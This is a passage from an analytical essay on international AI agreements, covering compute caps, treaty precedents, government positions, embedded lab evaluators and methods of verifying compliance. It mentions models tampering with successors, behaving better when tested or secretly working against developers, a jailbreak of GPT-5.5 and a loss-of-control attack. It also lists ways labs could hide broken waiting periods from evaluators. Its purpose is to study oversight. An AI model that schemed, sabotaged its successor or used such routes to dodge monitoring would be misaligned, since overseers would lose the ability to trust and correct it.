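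The G20's own statements on AI are cooperative but commit its members to little. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI governance as a race or a competition. He takes this as a sign that cooperation can survive rivalry elsewhere, but it could equally be a sign that polite wording is easy to agree on. The G20's 2019 AI principles are non-binding, and competition over AI continued after they were adopted.

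The US might also stay away. It skipped the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and did not join the leaders' declaration, which the other members adopted (Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). They could adopt a compact without the US, but it would then leave out most of the world's frontier labs.

British officials seem to be preparing for this. A senior figure told Politico that Britain needs something like a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Such countries have more leverage than you would expect from their AI labs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory those chips need. The Dutch and South Korean governments could together make access to these products conditional on joining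 the compact. Imposing that condition on the US would be a drastic step for allies that rely on it for defence, and there is no hint of it in Burnham's public plans.

### Red lines

An agreement can also prohibit a few things and leave most AI development alone. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced limits that no one may cross. Governments had not done so by early December 2026.

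The organisers' examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The last example directly addresses research automation. Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on something similar at a meeting in Beijing in 2024.

The word "authorisation" is the weak point, because a chief executive could approve a year of automated research with one signature. Agents would then design, train and test the next model with nobody checking their work, and the lab would still comply. A tighter version might require a named person to review the evidence and approve each new frontier training run, but that person would still depend on what the agents reported.

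Red lines work best for acts that are easy to recognise, such as firing a missile. Research automation increases gradually, and no particular score on an index like Anthropic's marks the point where AI assistance becomes self-improvement. Prohibiting an ability is also difficult because labs often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. It would be more practical to prohibit something a lab controls, such as letting a model start a large training run by itself.

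### A cap on training and a ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted the most detailed of the strict proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable until development can proceed safely. People could keep using existing models.

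The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers later training stages such as reinforcement learning, so a lab couldn't spend a year improving a permitted model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that the coalition monitors.

These numbers fit together. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. Sixteen of them would therefore manage

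16 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

At that speed they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a cluster below the limit could run small experiments but would need years to break the cap.

Like any compute threshold, the cap would weaken as software improved. It is about a thousandth of the compute needed for today's leading models, so a lab could match those models without exceeding the cap after roughly three to six years, depending on the pace of improvement. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Of the designs in the table, this one most clearly covers research automation, since it would stop AI agents from looking for better training methods even within the cap.

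Limits on research would restrict freedom more than any other part of the agreement, because governments would have to forbid people to work on certain ideas. The US has done this before with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it. But a weapon designer needs a laboratory and rare materials, while a better training method may start as a few lines of code. A ban broad enough to cover such methods might also block useful work on cheaper or safer models.

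A state that stayed outside the agreement would get no advanced chips and would face sanctions. If it seemed to be building superintelligence, members could sabotage its systems or use military force. States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. Threatening a data centre in China or the US would be riskier because both have nuclear weapons, so force adds little unless both countries have already joined.

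The US and China would also want different kinds of limit. Suppose Chinese labs are seven months behind, or about 9 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which was Epoch's average estimate. If both countries agreed to stop at today's American level, Chinese labs could catch up in seven months. If both agreed to gain no more than, say, 5 points a year, the gap would stay at 9 points. An American negotiator should therefore prefer a speed limit, while a Chinese negotiator should prefer a cap. MIRI's cap is so far below both countries' best models that neither could train a new one, but the US would give up the prospect of a growing lead.

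### How earlier treaties fared

Nuclear, biological and ozone agreements are the usual precedents. The table counts from the warning or proposal that started each process.

| Agreement | Time to agreement | In force | Who stayed out or cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 8 months, October 1962 to June 1963 | 1963 | Nobody |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 years, 1958–1963 | 1963 | France and China kept testing in the atmosphere |
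| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 10 years, 1958–1968 | 1970 | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 4 years, 1968–1972 | 1975 | The Soviet Union joined and cheated |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 13 years, 1974–1987 | 1989 | Some illegal production, but every UN member eventually joined |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline quickly because the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened them and neither had to give up a weapon. The attack on Hugging Face frightened far fewer people. This is a reason to prepare texts and technical standards, as AISI is doing, so that governments have something to sign if a worse incident changes their minds.

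#### Nuclear treaties

In 1946 the US offered to give up its atomic bombs under the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The US would disarm only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. They never agreed on the order, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Any strict AI agreement faces the same problem of who moves first. The US was also in its strongest bargaining position while it alone had the bomb, which is an argument for negotiating while it still leads in AI.

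The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Advanced chips are similar in that only a few companies can produce them. Unlike uranium, though, the same chips can do more as software improves. The treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, while others promised not to build any in return for peaceful nuclear technology. A similar AI agreement might give smaller countries access to good models, but it wouldn't stop the US and China from racing each other.

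The 1963 nuclear test ban is the closest precedent for an agreement that covers only what outsiders can see. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they banned tests everywhere else. After years of failed talks, negotiators finished this narrower treaty in twelve days. Radioactive fallout dropped, but both countries kept testing underground and developed new weapons. If an AI agreement capped only large training runs, labs could similarly shift their effort to small experiments and agents, where research automation happens.

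#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspections. Soon after joining, the Soviet Union set up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Talks on adding inspections failed in 2001, after the US rejected the draft.

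A small team can do biological research in an ordinary building, and the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Both are also true of AI research, but not of work on uranium. If the Manchester Compact ends up as four principles with no way to check compliance, its most likely precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention did make biological weapons disreputable, which has some value, but that didn't stop the Soviet Union, the country that wanted them most.

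#### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging case. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main ones. Within five years they had decided to phase them out almost completely. The protocol made this possible by letting a large majority tighten existing limits for all members without a new treaty. An agreement to cap compute would need the same rule, because more efficient software would make the cap too loose before parliaments could ratify a lower one.

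Members also stopped trading the chemicals with countries outside, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years and money to make the change. An AI agreement would offer chips in return for membership, but the US already withholds its best chips from China to stay ahead. The Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. China has little reason to accept limits in return for chips unless Washington is ready to sell them. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own supply. US chips will become a weaker incentive to join as that supply grows.

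The chemical industry also expected to sell substitutes. A lab that gives up a more capable model has no comparable substitute, apart from the trust it might earn.

A well-drafted agreement could at least reduce the fear of slowing down first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only after the US, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by both the US and China, so that neither would have to slow down before the other was bound.

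### Where governments stand

Trump has repeatedly rejected international limits on AI. A White House official said on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Later that month Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, 2026). He also ruled out working closely with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

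Reports differ on what kind of regulation Trump opposed in his speech in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "globalist regulation", but Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* quotes the phrase as "robust regulation". The second wording would rule out strict American laws as well as international ones. A day later he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and notes that he gave no details.

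The statements are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a bargain between two leaders. That would make a bilateral agreement more likely than a G20 one, though it might also be fragile. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, and a president can abandon a less formal deal, as Trump did in 2018 with the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Trump has two years left in office, after which a successor could do the same.

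Xi has been more consistent. In September he called for AI development that is "always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)), and in Shenzhen he asked the two countries to coordinate against safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). He has not publicly accepted a cap, a waiting period or foreign inspectors. Trump claimed before the September summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could rival any body that Western countries set up.

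The European Union regulates its own market more strictly than either, through the AI Act. In 2024 it also joined Britain and the US in signing the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first legally binding treaty on the subject. But the convention exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use, so it too largely doesn't cover what labs do with unreleased models. The EU has no lab at the very front, so it can influence the pace of AI development mainly through its market and through ASML. Anthropic's support for tighter controls on chip exports has already met opposition in the Netherlands.

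In his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to put guardrails on AI. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on AI's risks the next day. The Council can bind every member state without waiting for ratification. It did so in 2004, when it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. But the US and China can each veto such a resolution, so a resolution could extend an agreement between them to the rest of the world but couldn't replace that agreement. The General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither can issue binding rules.

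In September, Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker between these positions, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November he admitted that bringing the US and China together on supervising AI "feels challenging", but he thought governments had to aim for it (Hornung, 2026, *Burnham*). He plans to outline his ideas later in December in Miami, where Trump and Xi are also likely to meet again. Politico's sources expect him to begin private talks there rather than take any major public step.

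## Verifying that labs and countries comply

If nobody can check compliance, a limit on AI development could fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did. How hard a limit is to check depends on what it restricts. A large training run needs a building full of chips, which power companies and satellites can detect. A rule against using a finished model for research is harder to check, because the work happens on a lab's own computers and only someone with access to the records can see whether the lab is complying.

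### Why evaluators need to be inside the lab

Until recently, outside testers usually got a model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explains why testing at that stage misses serious risks. A lab may use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned model could tamper with its successor during that time. Safety also depends on the lab's procedures, such as monitoring every copy of the model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested.

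Evaluators who get access late can also have too little time to check a lab's safeguards. In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round a model's safeguards) in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI was not obliged to act on AISI's findings.

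Embedded evaluators are meant to fill these gaps. In his September essay, Amodei called them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. He wanted them to check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work on these terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed.

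METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic has ordinary reasons to protect all three, but withholding customer data and architecture makes a speed limit harder to verify. METR might not notice a researcher who used a new model through an ordinary customer account. Without the architecture, it would also find it harder to judge whether a model is a small upgrade or a new generation, which could determine whether a waiting period applies.

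Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of what deep access can achieve. McCandlish explained in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat that METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold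 for automated research.

An outsider compared a lab's private records with a limit the lab had set itself, which is close to what a regulator would need. But METR published its view on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date in question, when a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would already have ended. A late finding could still justify a fine, but it couldn't stop a lab from using the model too early.

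### What OpenAI has delivered

OpenAI's first trial of embedded evaluation ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two groups could not disclose what it had redacted on their own.

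OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four evaluators on 16 November, two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. The table compares the four evaluators' work with METR's and SecureBio's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or architecture |
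| SecureBio at Anthropic | Risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it talks to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
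| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found these terms much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with that employee. This rule would probably deter employees from reporting a broken promise to Apollo.

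OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The projects may still be useful. Apollo has six people on site for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Nobody outside the company could otherwise assess those tests.

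However, Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four evaluators checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI paused training again, no evaluator would be responsible for telling rivals what had stopped and when it restarted.

### Bank supervisors and auditors

Amodei cites supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, while six people at a frontier lab would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

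More staff would help, but banking shows that they don't guarantee effective oversight. In 2012, one American regulator had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase when a trading desk in London lost more than $6 billion. Finding a problem is also not enough if it goes unfixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

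By law, a bank also can't send its supervisors away, and lying to them is a crime. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Voluntary evaluators can at most publish a complaint or leave, though that still gives them some influence over a company that cares about its reputation.

The labs also choose who evaluates them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter, which replaced its main federal regulator with one that had a reputation for being easier and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress later abolished the regulator. A lab that can choose between evaluators has the same temptation to pick the easier one, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

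Payment can make evaluators more dependent on the labs they evaluate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. METR works unpaid, though Anthropic gives it free tokens. By contrast, Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. Tom's Guide also reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, whereas The American Conservative described Anthropic as paying Accenture that sum.

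In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. American law has since barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method borrowed from auditing, in which the developer makes specific safety claims, evaluators try to prove or disprove them, and the public gets the result. This would work well for a speed limit on AI development. A lab could claim, for example, that between two dates no copy of its new model wrote code for the next pretraining run. An evaluator can check that claim against records much more easily than a promise to "proceed carefully".

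### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports cover what a lab has noticed and chosen to classify as an incident. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and the count depends on what the state considers a loss of control. A reporting rule needs to define "incident" so that the lab doesn't decide what counts as one.

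Employees can report what the company leaves out. California's SB 53 protects staff who handle safety risks if they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Breaking a waiting period might not count as a catastrophic danger, but reporting it should still be protected if the lab had written the wait into the safety framework that the law requires it to follow. However, the first person to see the breach might be an engineer on the pretraining team, who may not count as protected staff.

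Money is another obstacle to whistleblowing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. If California did the same, the reward would be at most $300,000 per violation, because its fines are capped at $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the value of the shares a senior researcher could lose.

OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Zvi reports that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration, and he does not claim to know whether it was justified. All three say the new evaluation terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Even if the company had good grounds for the firings, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, so METR's proposal that labs allow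 private interviews with staff has become more important.

### How much room a secret training run needs

Governments can't expect a rival to let their officials read its labs' internal messages, so they would have to rely more on physical evidence. For a big training run there is plenty. Suppose a country secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip completes

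4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The run therefore needs 10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21), or about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the site needs 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes use. At $30,000 each, the chips alone cost nearly $1 billion.

A site like this is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the construction, the substation and the rows of cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Grid operators know where the electricity goes. If the country builds its own gas turbines instead, they give off heat too. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of today's leading ones, would need ten times as many chips and 450 megawatts.

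The country could make the run harder to spot by slowing it down or splitting it up. If the run took a year instead of 90 days, it would need about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. If it were split across ten sites for 90 days, each site would need 4.5 megawatts, which would not stand out among factories and ordinary data centres. But training across distant sites is slower and harder, and a model that takes a year to train may be out of date by then.

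Satellite images don't show what a data centre is doing. A site training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so power and satellite data are most useful for finding sites that a country has not declared.

### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors could find smaller sites by tracking chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that countries report their advanced AI chips to an international organisation, with an identifier and location for each. They would also report the machines that make the chips. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips in undeclared places and for chips without the required features. They would not need to find every chip, because a few hundred can't complete a frontier training run in a useful time.

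Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave the factory. Chips already in use are harder to count. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling restricted Nvidia chips to China, and a registry that starts with wrong numbers could miss a whole cluster.

At a declared site, inspectors can check a sample. If 1% of the listed chips are missing and inspectors look for 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

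1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

The size of the site hardly affects this figure, so even a centre with 100,000 chips would need only a short visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) takes as its model an arms control treaty that allowed a limited number of structured inspections to count specific hardware. The New START treaty between the US and Russia, for example, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Such inspections are fragile, though, and those under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

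Between visits, inspectors could check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The method also fails if the owner extracts the key and puts it in another machine. Nvidia has developed optional location software for its chips, but an agreement would need a version that works even when the owner tries to cheat.

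### Proving what a cluster computed

Even a perfect count of chips doesn't show what they are used for. Under one proposal, chips would log their activity, and inspectors would compare the logs with the projects a lab had declared. If a cluster could have done 10^26 FLOP in three months and the declared work accounted for only 80% of that, the lab would have to explain the other 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared run. During training, the lab would save snapshots of the model and register a digital fingerprint of each, so it couldn't change them later. Inspectors would pick a few stretches at random, retrain from one snapshot to the next with the declared data, and compare the results. If the lab split the run into 10,000 stretches and falsified 5% of them, repeating 60 stretches would expose the lie about 95% of the time and take only 0.6% of the original computing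 power.

Inspectors would find it hard today to check a declared training run by repeating it. Chips can round numbers slightly differently when they do the same calculations in another order, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, which a lab might exploit to cheat. They would also need the lab's weights and data, which are its most valuable secrets. One solution would be to have machines check the run in a data centre that both sides trusted and release only the result. Repeating a declared run also can't reveal an undeclared one.

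| Method | What it can show | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared sites | In use for other purposes |
| Chip registry | Who should have which chips | Companies have sales records, but there is no international registry |
| Location checks | That a chip is near where its owner claims | Early products, not yet secure against a determined owner |
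| Data-centre inspection | That declared chips are present | Well established for weapons, not for AI |
| Activity logs and repeated training | That declared work matches what the chips did | Mostly research |
| Sealed processors that enforce rules on each chip | That a chip can't do forbidden work | Research |

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research before anyone can use them. It recommends early work on trusted data centres, chip tracking and the protection of model weights, because governments could also use many of these methods on their own companies. If Burnham's compact is ready to sign in late 2027, inspectors will probably have to start with visits, sales records and satellites.

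### Research leaves a much smaller trace

All of these methods are designed to detect large training runs, but an existing model can do research without one. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 10^12 FLOP for a model with 500 billion parameters. At Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens for an AI research task of up to eight hours, one task takes 5 × 10^17 FLOP. One chip could do this in about 20 minutes if it generated text as efficiently as it trains, but chips are much less efficient at generating text, so a more cautious estimate is three and a half hours.

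At that rate, 1,000 chips could complete about 7,000 such tasks a day on 1.4 megawatts. The chips would do the same kind of calculation as when they serve customers, so neither the power bill nor a simple activity log would reveal the research. The experiments that agents launch also need chips, but a lab can split that work into many small jobs.

Some proposals would make this gap worse. The 2025 survey suggests developing chips that can run models but not train them, which countries might supervise less closely. These chips could help enforce a cap on training, but a country could also fill a building with them and run research agents that write code and plan experiments. It would still need other chips to test the agents' ideas.

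Anthropic's record suggests that chip inspectors might not notice when a lab's progress speeds up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration, so inspectors who tracked only the size of its training runs would have had no reason to suspect a change.

Better algorithms also reduce the size of the training run that inspectors have to find. The next table starts with the 32,000-chip run and shows what it would take to train an equally capable model in 90 days on the same type of chip.

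| Years later | If software improves threefold a year | If it improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts | 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 11,000 chips, 15 megawatts | 3,200 chips, 4.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 3,600 chips, 5 megawatts | 320 chips, 0.45 megawatts |
| 3 | 1,200 chips, 1.7 megawatts | 32 chips, 0.05 megawatts |

After three years at the faster rate, the hardware for the training run would fit in a small room. Inspectors could track ever smaller clusters, but they would then have to search many more ordinary businesses and universities. If AI agents speed up the search for better algorithms, a cap on training will be enforceable for less time. If an agreement doesn't cover automated research, inspectors could therefore lose the ability to enforce its limits on training too.

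### Records that could reveal a broken waiting period

Inside a lab, evaluators have much better evidence. A lab that broke a waiting period would leave traces in several systems.

| Record | What it could reveal | How a lab might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | When the model was finished, so when the wait began | Use an unfinished version |
| Logs of requests to the model | Which teams used it and how much | Work through a customer account |
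| History of changes to the code | Pretraining code that the new model wrote | Have a person copy out its suggestions |
| List of jobs on the cluster | Experiments that the new model launched | Launch them from an older model's account |
| Sources of training data | Text the new model wrote for its successor | Mislabel the source |

A lab could falsify one of these more easily than all of them, so evaluators should compare them. Suppose the new model generates 100 billion tokens during the wait, and the safety and security teams, which are allowed to use it, can account for 70 billion. The remaining 30 billion would be enough for 60,000 research tasks of the size described above. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a badly labelled test, but the evaluators would know to ask about it.

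To stop a lab from rewriting its logs after a complaint, the law could require it to send the regulator a digital fingerprint of them each day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if the lab later changed the logs even slightly, they would no longer match it.

Evaluators can't tell safety research from other research by records alone, so they would have to read a sample of the work and talk to the people involved. They would need access to code, messages and staff across the company, which METR may have at Anthropic but no evaluator has at OpenAI. They would also have to report within days.

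It is hard to imagine the US and China giving each other that kind of access. Each government might instead appoint evaluators for its own labs and share their conclusions, but the other government would have to trust that those evaluators were free to report a breach. An agreement would be easier to verify if it limited things both governments can count, such as chips and large training runs, but the labs could still automate much of their research within those limits.
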